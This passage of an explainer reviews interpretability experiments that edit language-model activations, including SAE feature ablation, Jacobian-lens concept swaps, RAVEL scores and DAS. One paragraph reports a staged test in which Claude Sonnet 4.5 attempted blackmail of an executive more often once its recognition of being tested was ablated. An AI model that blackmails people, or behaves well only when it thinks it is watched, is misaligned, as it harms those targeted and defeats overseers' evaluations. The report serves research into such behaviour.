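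Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely changed the Texas features. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The model loses the place in one case and the kind of answer in the other, much as Gemma did when Deng and colleagues ablated a country or a relation. General damage would not produce this pattern. The measurements on intermediate features also locate the change on one of the two paths before it reaches the answer, which the Gemma experiments did not do.

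### Inhibition below zero

Lindsey and colleagues did not set the features to zero, however. They clamped them to a negative multiple of their original strength. For a single feature with strength a and direction d, clamping to −m·a gives

h′ = h − (1 + m)·a·d

so with m = 1 the edit is already twice the size of a zero-ablation. Feature strengths are never negative in an ordinary run, which means that later layers receive an input they have not met before.

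Clamping a group of features to a negative value can make the group look necessary when it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature turns on when its input is above 1, and that it gets 6 from the Dallas features and 4 from elsewhere. Setting the Dallas features to zero leaves an input of 4, so the Texas feature stays on. Clamping them to minus their original strength gives −6 + 4 = −2, so it turns off. The inhibition results therefore show that the Dallas features affect the answer, but are weaker evidence that the model needs those features.

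The patching method also guarantees some of the effects on other features. The experimenter picks an intervention layer and holds the activations before it at their edited values, which prevents indirect effects there. Any feature before that layer then changes by exactly the direct effect in the attribution graph, so their agreement does not test the graph. The model can depart from the prediction only after that layer, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect or because a multi-step chain in the graph does not exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the answer. The switch from Austin to other capitals is a real result, whereas the method may guarantee part of the fall in the Texas features after Dallas is inhibited.

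### Sacramento

To test the Texas step more directly, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Almost any large disturbance will stop a model from outputting "Austin", but very few will make it output "Sacramento". Even if damage always made the model name one of the other 49 state capitals at random, it would name Sacramento about 2% of the time. The real odds are probably higher, because California is mentioned more often than Wyoming, but the experimenters knew in advance which capital to expect. A successful swap can still come with damage, such as worse arithmetic or French, which only unrelated prompts would reveal.

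A more serious alternative is that the California features simply promote the word "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping a separate "say Sacramento" group, which they did not inject, but a feature that is active on text about California could also promote the name of its capital. Asking a second question under the same swap, such as what the state's largest city is, would address this. Deng and colleagues did the equivalent in Gemma, where one pair of edits produced Nigeria's capital, currency and language.

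Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for other places, and those for places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger injection to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt activates, which is plausible for a prompt that asks about a "state". But if an experimenter can strengthen the injection until the expected capital appears, success at high strength is less informative than success at the features' normal strength.

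The Dallas prompt was also selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They call the case studies existence proofs. The Texas experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal step for Texas on this prompt, but it provides little evidence about how often the model reasons this way.

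### A direction for every word in the vocabulary

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the same kind of question with a new method, the Jacobian lens. It gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary and doesn't need a dictionary. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

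The method starts from a small nudge. If one changes the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t, the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones change too. For a small enough nudge the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens uses the average of that matrix:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

The average runs over the starting positions t, the later positions t′ and a thousand prompts similar to pretraining text. The model's unembedding matrix W_U turns a final-layer vector into logits, so the product W_U J_ℓ estimates how a change at layer ℓ would shift every logit, ignoring the normalisation before the unembedding. Each row of this product is one token's lens vector v. The dot product of v_China with an activation roughly measures how strongly that activation pushes the model towards saying "China",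 now or later in the text.

Averaging matters because a concept's effect on the output of a single prompt depends on how that prompt uses it. After "the capital of France is", slightly strengthening France in the activation makes "Paris" more likely. On a wine label, it might favour "Bordeaux". Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts should mostly cancel these specific effects and leave the tendency to say "France".

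A lens vector comes with a label, so nobody has to guess what it means by reading a feature's top passages. However, only concepts with a single-token name get a vector, and the readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Because the method picks directions by their effect on words, we would expect changing v_France to change whether the model says "France", so the informative tests are those where the answer is a different word.

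Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations one can build by combining a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any layer.

### Exchanging France for China

To swap two countries, Gurnee and colleagues read off how much of v_France and of v_China an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything outside the plane of those two vectors alone. Writing c_F and c_C for the amounts, the edit simplifies to

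h′ = h − (c_F − c_C)(v_France − v_China)

The researchers applied the same edit at every token across a band of intermediate layers, whatever the prompt asked. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) reports that the model then answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia to prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The experiment that produced the answer Sacramento did not include further questions like these.

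Restricting the swap to intermediate layers also means that it doesn't just hide the word "France" from the model, although the lens vector still belongs to that word. Most of the Gemma ablations began at the first layer, but the swap starts only after the model has processed "France" normally through about the first third of its layers.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items in each category and four questions about each item. Each category had twelve ordered pairs of items per question, for 192 trials in total. The predicted answer ranked first after the swap in 76 trials, or 40%. The swap worked most reliably for countries, so it must have succeeded in at least 19 of their 48 trials. It worked poorly for number words.

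Doubling the strength of the swap raised success to 101 of 192. If an activation contains 10 units of France and none of China, the ordinary swap leaves 0 units of France and 10 of China, while the double swap leaves −10 and 20. The double swap therefore pushes France below zero, as the inhibition experiments did with Texas, so the ordinary swap's lower success rate is the cleaner result.

Most failures occurred when the source concept was only weakly present before the edit. This is partly because the formula makes the edit proportional to c_F − c_C, which is close to zero when neither concept is strongly present. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small integers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the lens vectors miss. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept.

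### A passage that stays Spanish

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped the lens vectors of two languages at the tokens of the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and gave "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency before the euro. Across eight passages, the answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial.

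Yet when asked to continue the passage, the edited model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. These tests check directly for general damage, and they show that the edit that redirected the model's answers about authors and currencies left its writing intact.

The result also complicates any claim to have removed a concept, because a model that can no longer name a language may still be able to write in it. The edited model still used the information that the passage was Spanish to choose words. One reason may be that the edit changed the question tokens and not the passage, so the model could still draw on the Spanish words when continuing. Gurnee and colleagues take the broader view that routine text continuation does not depend on the J-space.

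### Countries that the prompt only implies

Prompts like the one about Dallas provide the strongest test of whether a lens vector is more than a response to a word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 such prompts. In one, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping spider for ant changes the answer to 6. Across all 50 prompts, swapping the unstated intermediate step for a random one of the same type produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

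This result could occur without any intermediate step. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited replies by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Suppose the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus a direction for being a capital city. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might then add "French" and "capital" in parallel, without first identifying France and looking up its capital. Swapping France for another country would change the answer only because the France vector is part of the Paris vector.

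On this account, swapping the answer should work at least as well as swapping the country, and at the same depth. But in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which Nanda accepts as evidence against the simple account. In his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer worked better throughout. He suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, and included pairs such as France and Paris that really are related in the way the simple account describes. So a successful country swap must be compared with an answer swap before it counts as evidence of a separate step for the country, and that comparison gave opposite results in these two models.

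Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether the lens vectors matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. For each unspoken step in 90 prompts, they averaged the activations over other prompts that implied the same concept, then subtracted the average over all the steps. This gave them a direction for each concept, such as China, without using the lens. They then split each direction into a part made of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

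Swapping only the lens part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the plain lens vectors (60%). Swapping the much larger remainder redirected it in 28%. Holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values during the remainder swap, so that later layers could not rebuild them, reduced the success rate to 6%. Tiwari and colleagues had found something similar in Gemma, where the features that moved a probe most were not the ones that moved the answers.

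A related test controlled for the size of the edits, which could otherwise explain this result. The model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. With every edit scaled to the same magnitude, swapping along the lens part of a concept's direction brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the direction. Because the task is to say the word, it favours vectors chosen for making the model say words. The result on unspoken steps is harder to explain that way.

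### Suppressing the J-space as a whole

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's active contents without targeting a particular concept. At each token, they found the ten lens vectors most strongly present and set the activation's projection onto each to zero, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They exempted the lens vectors for the unmodified model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the word the model was about to output.

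With the widest band, accuracy on the prompts with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text prediction got worse by much less at most positions. Across fourteen tasks, the modified Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a given passage, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. It fell well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 on open trivia questions, translation, summaries and sonnets. Accuracy on school maths problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the ones it would have had to hold internally.

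The ablation leaves many tasks intact, so it does not disable the model entirely. But moderate general damage might produce the same pattern, because many of the surviving tasks let the model pick from listed options or copy from a text, while most of the failing ones require it to produce something new. A control on a different task is some evidence against this explanation. When Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Opus described their own stream of consciousness, suppressing the J-space sharply reduced their use of experiential language, while other perturbations of matched size left it near its usual level.

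Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the tasks that can run without the J-space, and completing "the capital of France is" looks like such a task. Swapping in China still changes the answer, so a country's lens vector can be enough to redirect an answer that the model might have reached without it. Like the Nigeria swaps in Gemma, the France swap doesn't show that the model needs what was replaced. Removing v_France alone, on the same prompts, would test that.

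### Removing a concept or a word

When a lens vector is removed rather than swapped for another, it is harder to tell whether the model has lost the concept or is only less likely to write the word. Nanda raises this problem about an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, in which Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive in a staged scenario. When they ablated the lens vectors of words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had been making the model less likely to attempt blackmail.

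Nanda's "boring hypothesis" is that the edit only kept the model from writing certain words. A model's earlier words influence its later ones, so banning those words from its output might have had much the same effect. He still expects that the edit had some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test. This worry applies less to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, which are single answers and differ from the word whose vector changed.

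Nanda also points out that a lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it removes only part of the concept. Negative steering, which pushes the vector to negative values, can compensate. But if the vector is v = d + ε, with d the true direction and ε the error, subtracting k·v also subtracts k·ε, so stronger steering adds more error. His team ran into this with Qwen, where some Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences. Ablating them had little effect, but negative steering at the greatest strength that still left the text coherent made the model miss more puns and wordplay. Nanda notes that it is always hard to rule out that such steering just breaks the model.

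A study of Minerva-7B, an open model trained mainly on Italian and English, tested lens ablation against several controls. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, confronted it with false statements, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They picked the 25 prompts on which the model accepted the falsehood although the true name ranked among the top ten tokens in the lens. Then they removed the false name's direction at every token in layers 19 to 29 of 32:

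h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

where v̂ is the lens vector scaled to length 1. Unlike subtracting one SAE feature, this removes everything that lies along the direction.

Two people judged the answers without knowing which edit had produced each one. They found 11 corrected, 5 partly corrected, 6 unchanged and 3 worse. The table compares these results with those from removing other directions on the same 25 prompts.

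| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed at all |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction of equal norm | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Linear probe for true and false premises | 0 | 3 |

The annotators read only the outputs for the false name and the random direction. For the unrelated token and the true name, Davide and Collovà searched the text for the right answer. This method could overcount corrections but not miss many. They inferred the probe's count of zero from a similar search. The difference of 11 to 0 between the false name and the random direction is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001), though 18 of the 25 prompts presented the falsehood in the same way.

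The controls are weaker than they look. Removing two directions of equal norm can change the activation by different amounts, because the size of each edit depends on how much of the activation lies along that direction. Minerva's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically captures 1/√4096 of the activation's length, or about 1.6%. The false name's direction presumably captured much more, and removing it changed three times as many outputs as removing a random direction.

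Davide and Collovà regard removing the true name as the control that rules out general disturbance as the cause. But removing the true name changed only 12 outputs, compared with 22 for the wrong name, and an edit that suppresses the right answer was unlikely to restore it. It would have been a harder test to ablate a different, equally active wrong name, or to enlarge random edits until they also changed 22 outputs.

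Even with perfect controls, the corrections might come from suppressing a word. If the true name is already a strong candidate, blocking the false name could lead the model to output the true one without changing anything it represents about either. Two other results favour this reading. In one, the ablation instead used each false name's row of the unembedding matrix, the direction that directly sets that word's logit. This restored the true name on 12 prompts, compared with 13 for the lens vector, as judged by automatic text matching.

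They also removed the true name's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The name disappeared from 99 of the answers, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction. The sentences around it remained well formed. On one prompt, the model wrote that the Mona Lisa was the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter", still giving Leonardo's nationality and profession but not his name.

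## Changing a city's country without changing its continent

In Minerva, the edit removed Leonardo's name but kept his nationality and profession, though only on a single prompt. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures this selectivity over thousands of prompts. The prompts are about attributes of an entity, such as a city's country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. A method does well if it finds features that change one attribute without changing the others.

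In RAVEL, an intervention has to change a city's country without changing its language. In the country experiments in Gemma, by contrast, Deng and colleagues wanted the capital, currency and language to change together when they replaced China with Nigeria.

### Moving Paris to Japan

Suppose a researcher has identified some features that seem to encode a city's country. To test them with an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the features' values at "Tokyo", then runs it on "Paris is in the country of" and replaces their values at "Paris" with the recorded ones. If the features encode only the country, the model should now answer "Japan". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" and "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe".

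Huang and colleagues compute two scores and average them:

Cause = share of questions about the target attribute that get the second city's answer

Isolation = share of questions about the other attributes that keep the first city's answer

Disentanglement = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

The isolation score is itself an average over the other attributes. The table gives the scores for five idealised edits, with language and continent as the other attributes.

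| Edit at "Paris" | Country | Language | Continent | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | France | French | Europe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everything replaced | Japan | Japanese | Asia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output damaged | the | the | the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country and continent replaced | Japan | French | Asia | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Only country replaced | Japan | French | Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

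Replacing everything turns Paris into Tokyo, so the model gives the intended answer about the country but wrong answers to every other question. Replacing nothing has the opposite result. Both average 50%, so a method can reach that score without separating the country from other attributes. When Huang and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the last token of the entity's name in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the average was only 40.5% on entities that the other methods had not seen in training and 39.5% on unseen prompt wordings. Presumably some answers were right for neither entity, for example when a name had several tokens and the edit reached only the last one.

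Exchanging values has two advantages over ablation. First, each feature takes a value it had on another prompt, whereas zero may be a value it never takes at the name of a city. The combination of values is still artificial, since no ordinary text describes a city with Tokyo's country and Paris's other attributes. Second, as in the Sacramento experiment, the researcher predicts a particular new answer and not just the loss of the old one. RAVEL's cities lie in 158 countries, so a damaged model would rarely answer "Japan" by accident. It would be much more likely to name a predicted continent by accident, because there are only six.

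The isolation score also detects general damage, as the third row of the table shows, but only if the damage affects answers to other questions about the same city. RAVEL scores short answers, so a model that named the right country and then wrote gibberish would not lose any points. RAVEL also doesn't test whether an edit affects other entities. If a prompt mentioned both Paris and Lima, an edit at "Paris" might change what the model later wrote about Lima without affecting either score.

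Features that only promote the word "Japan" could also pass, because they probably wouldn't affect the answer to the language question, where "Japan" doesn't fit. A question about the currency in Paris would help expose them, because the answer "yen" depends on the country but doesn't contain its name.

### Edits that change too much

The strongest methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison do not use a dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by trial: it exchanges the part of the activation along those directions, checks the model's answer, and adjusts the directions until the answers come out as wanted. With h for the Paris activation, h* for the Tokyo activation, and the learned directions as the rows of W, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the edit is

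h′ = h + WᵀW(h* − h)

In the original form of DAS, training rewards only the change in the target attribute. On cities not seen in training, the edit produced the second city's country in 84% of cases but left the other attributes unchanged in only 30%. Huang and colleagues then added a reward for leaving the other attributes unchanged. With this reward, the edit produced the second city's country in 66% of cases and left the other attributes unchanged in 83%.

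The directions from the original DAS carried most of the model's information about the city. Someone who tested only the country would have found that they worked in five cases out of six, and might well have mistaken them for directions specific to the country. Experiments like the Sacramento one are open to the same mistake.

Country and language were particularly hard to separate, and all five supervised methods did poorly on this pair, including the version of DAS with the extra reward. The features may contain too much, or the model may infer the language from the country. A model that takes Paris to be in Japan should answer "Japanese", just as Claude inferred Austin from Texas. RAVEL counts that answer as a failure, whereas Gurnee and colleagues counted it as a success when swapping France for China also changed the language and continent. A low isolation score could therefore result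 from badly chosen features or from a sensible inference by the model. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and regard that as a finding about how it organises its knowledge.

The layer of the edit also matters. With the improved DAS, the isolation score for country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 of 32 to 0.8 at layer 16. In earlier layers, the directions didn't work for cities outside the training set. This fits the suspicion that the early part of Gemma's China component represents little beyond the word "China". If early layers mainly represent a city's name, an edit there would swap the name and so change every fact about the city, including its continent.

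The SAE features in this comparison averaged 48.6% on unseen entities and 46.8% on unseen wordings. Llama 2 answers about 95% of the unedited prompts correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 48%. For some attributes, the best SAE edit did almost nothing. On a city's language, it scored 92% for isolation and 5% for cause. The low scores may be due to how the features were chosen rather than to the dictionary. Huang and colleagues chose them with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute, but Tiwari and colleagues found, as did Guo and colleagues, that the features that predict a concept are often not the ones that change the answer.

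### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed that weakness by choosing features for their effect. They gave each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1, and set its strength to

(1 − m)·a + m·a*

where a is its strength on the first city's prompt and a* its strength on the second's. Training adjusts all the mask values together until the model gives the wanted answers, and gradually forces each one to 0 (keep) or 1 (exchange). Because the procedure is the same for any set of features, it allows a fair comparison between SAE features and the plain dimensions of the activation, which this literature calls neurons.

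GPT-2 small is a weak model from 2019, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the 40 cities that had a one-token name and whose country and continent the model could correctly give. Pairing each city with all 40, including itself, gives 1,600 exchanges for country and 1,600 for continent. They reserved a fifth of these for testing. They compared four public SAEs: one from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research, whose training also took the model's output into account. The table gives the layer 1 results for exchanging the country, in percent.

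| Features exchanged | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Apollo SAE, output only | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 |

At layer 5, the neurons averaged 73, the OpenAI SAE 70, the other SAEs between 44 and 64, and DAS 94. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs do not reliably match even the neurons.

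The neurons themselves are a very weak baseline. To change the country at layer 1, the mask exchanged 89% of them, which is close to replacing the whole city. The continent still stayed correct in 46% of cases, probably because many pairs of cities share a continent, so turning Paris into Rome leaves "Europe" correct. The mask for changing the continent exchanged only 12% of the neurons and kept the country in 97% of cases. It still produced the second city's continent in 48%, presumably because in most of those cases the two cities already shared a continent.

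Suppose that about 47% of the pairs share a continent. When the country should change, replacing everything would get every country right and keep the continent in 47% of cases, for an average score of about 73. When the continent should change, replacing nothing would score the same, because every country would stay the same and 47% of the continents would already be right. The neurons and the OpenAI SAE scored between 71 and 73 on both tasks, so they barely separate country from continent, if at all. In such tests, the score for replacing everything or nothing depends on how often the two entities agree, and it can be well above the 0.5 in the Paris and Tokyo example.

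Much of the Bloom SAE's problem comes from reconstruction error. Passing the activation through it without exchanging anything reduced the model's accuracy on these facts to 56%. The corresponding accuracy for the Apollo SAE that was also trained on later layers is 1%. That is hard to reconcile with the 86% of country answers that were right after the exchange, and one of the two numbers may be wrong.

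From the success of DAS, Chaudhary and Geiger infer that GPT-2 small keeps country and continent in separate subspaces. If so, the dictionaries missed a distinction that the model makes, and the model doesn't derive a city's continent from its country, since the continent stays the same when the country changes. However, the same forty cities occur in both the training and the test exchanges. DAS adjusts hundreds of thousands of parameters using about 1,100 training exchanges per attribute, so it may have partly fitted these particular cities. In Llama 2, directions from early layers worked poorly on new cities, and layer 1 is the earliest layer in this experiment.

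### Larger models in 2025

Karvonen and colleagues included RAVEL in their benchmark for SAEs, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They asked about the country, continent and language of cities and about the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. For each SAE they trained a mask on 7,000 exchanges, half of which should change the answer, while the rest should leave it unchanged. They then tested the mask on 3,000 others. They also trained a mask together with DAS directions to see what supervision could achieve, and this combination scored 0.87.

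Among seven types of SAE, the Matryoshka type did best at typical settings, with 40 to 200 features active at a time, and the standard ReLU type did worst. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features, scored between 0.72 and 0.74 in later experiments on the same layer, well below 0.87.

What Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption could plausibly explain the ranking. Every Indian city is in Asia, so a feature for Asia would always be active alongside one for India. Training penalises active features, and the SAE can activate one fewer for Indian cities by learning a feature for India and another for "Asia except India". The India feature then also encodes the continent, so transferring it to another city changes both country and continent. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of different sizes, in which the small ones must rely on general features such as Asia.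 Matryoshka SAEs also scored best on the measure of absorption.

In other tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after the edit, so that only the chosen features change. In RAVEL, adding it back lowered the cause score and often lowered the average by about 0.02, so they left it out. The error on a Paris prompt probably still contains some information about France, which interferes with the imported values. Omitting the error makes "Japan" more likely, but part of the success then comes from deleting something that nobody has identified. A difference of 0.02 is small, at least for an edit at one layer.

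Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the city questions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as part of *MIB*, a general benchmark for interpretability methods. Half of the exchanges should change the answer and half should not. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the prediction, at each method's best layer.

| | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
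| Gemma 2, country | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemma 2, continent | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Gemma 2, language | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1, country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1, continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1, language | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |

The SAE features scored one point higher than the neurons in two comparisons and two to nine points lower in four. For countries in Gemma, they did no better than exchanging the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no improvement on neurons for this purpose. DAS scored highest in every row, but it predicted only about two thirds of the answers on country. The scores are not comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who used different questions and included the laureates.

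The Gemma dictionaries belong to the same public collection that Deng and colleagues used for their country swaps, which succeeded in 96% of cases. The two results are compatible, because Deng and colleagues edited many layers at once and exchanged one country, with all its facts, for another, whereas Mueller and colleagues edited one layer and tried to change only some of the facts about a city. A dictionary can be good enough to replace China with Nigeria but still be unable to change Paris's country to Japan without also changing its language.

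### Dictionaries with random parts

A trained mask selects whichever features produce the wanted answers from a dictionary of tens of thousands, so it might score well even if the features were partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this, again at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and versions with some part frozen at its random starting values, then ran RAVEL on all of them. The table gives the scores for the BatchTopK type.

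| Version | What stays random | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction stays near its random start | 0.73, rising to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each feature responds to | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | Each direction stays exactly at its random start | 0.57–0.62 |

The paper's summary gives 0.73 for the versions with random parts and 0.72 for full training, but only the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73. The two versions with a completely fixed part scored about 0.1 or more lower.

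The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. Training can move them as long as they keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this condition and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its start. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn these features a long way towards something useful, so their success doesn't show that random features edit as well as learned ones. It better supports the claim that directions forced to stay far from any ideal can edit as well as directions trained without that constraint.

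Because training the mask automatically finds combinations of features that work together, a successful edit is weaker evidence that any one feature represents the concept. A set of features can contain the difference between France and Japan without any one of them representing countries, just as a north-east arrow and a south-east arrow can add up to an eastward move although neither points east. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule this out, because a combination that captures the difference will work on those too. A high RAVEL score supports the claim that the selected features, as a group, carry a city's country more or less separately from its other attributes.

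Interpretable labels do not fully justify the inference. In the same experiments, soft-frozen features scored almost as high on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on this measure, yet edits with that dictionary reached 0.63 on RAVEL. Whether 0.63 represents much real editing depends on what replacing everything or nothing would score, which need not be 0.5, as the example of the forty cities illustrates.

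The objection applies less to experiments that don't search for a working combination. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the Texas and California features before they intervened, and Deng and colleagues chose among two or three components per prompt. Neither group tuned a mask with tens of thousands of settings on thousands of examples. Their edits could still have worked through groups of features whose individual labels are wrong, but the researchers had far fewer chances to find such a group by optimisation.

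*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, explicitly not of SAEs themselves. It proposes the partly random versions as a baseline, because clearly beating them is better evidence that a new kind of SAE has meaningful features than a high score alone. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE beats the completely frozen versions by about 0.1 but does not beat the soft-frozen one.

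## Whether ablating French and culture features removes knowledge

The tests on countries and cities all score the answers a model gives. A model can stop giving an answer because it no longer has the information or because it has become less likely to say it. For example, an edited model that stops writing French may no longer understand it, or may understand it as well as before but write English instead, and the drop in French output would look the same in both cases.

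Ablation changes activations during a single run, not the model's weights, so it doesn't permanently delete facts. It can remove knowledge only in the sense that the model can't use the information for anything during the ablation. If the model can still use the information to understand a text or pick the right answer from a list, the ablation has only suppressed the expression of that knowledge.

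Suppression can also cover much more than a single word such as "Beijing". An edit might make a model avoid everything related to China, including Beijing, the yuan and Mandarin. The model would then answer questions about China's currency and Peru's capital just as it would if the edit had removed the concept of China.

### One French feature in Gemma 3

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) tests this distinction with languages. The researchers suppressed monolingual features, which are specific to one language, in Google's Gemma 3, then measured how well the model could produce, comprehend and translate that language. Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's French writing but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers conclude that understanding French and tending to generate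 it are separate mechanisms, and that such edits bias the model's output without changing its knowledge.

This argument depends mostly on the comprehension result. MMLU is in English, so an unchanged score is evidence against general damage but doesn't show whether the model still understands French. Translation can separate reading French from writing it. An edit that affects only writing should impair translation into French but not translation from French.

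Writing French might fail before comprehension simply because it is harder. If an ablation weakened all of the model's information about French by half, the model might still answer questions about a French passage by relying on names and words that resemble English ones, but no longer write coherent French. One could check this by strengthening the ablation to see whether comprehension eventually fails too, or by looking for a feature whose ablation impairs comprehension more than writing.

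The language swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to such an opposite effect, because it impaired the model's reports about a passage's language but not the model's writing. The two experiments differ in model, method and edited tokens, and naming a language is only a small part of understanding it. Together, though, they make it less likely that writing is just the first ability to fail.

The opposing view, that reading and writing share one code, appears in the subtitle of *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). In one experiment, the researchers ablated single attention heads and whole attention or MLP sublayers, then compared the damage to comprehension with the damage to production. They used graded scores instead of right-or-wrong ones and accounted for KL divergence so that severe edits would not distort the comparison. The design suits the question well, but they withdrew the statistic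 linking the two kinds of damage because a term shared by both scores explained it.

A shared term like this can easily create a spurious correlation. If X, Y and Z are independent and have equal variance, the scores X − Z and Y − Z have a correlation of 0.5. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence against the French result.

A more serious limit is that the French result comes from ablating one feature, and the model may have other French features that are enough for reading French. This ablation did not remove the model's knowledge of French, but the broader conclusion that edits to SAE features are shallow also requires ablating larger sets of features.

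### What a loss on French text measures

An earlier study seems to disagree, because it describes the ablation of language features as a loss of ability. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, are a different team from the one that ablated countries in Gemma. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature and language, they computed a score

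ν = μ − γ

where μ is the feature's mean strength on text in that language and γ is the average of its mean strengths on the other nine.

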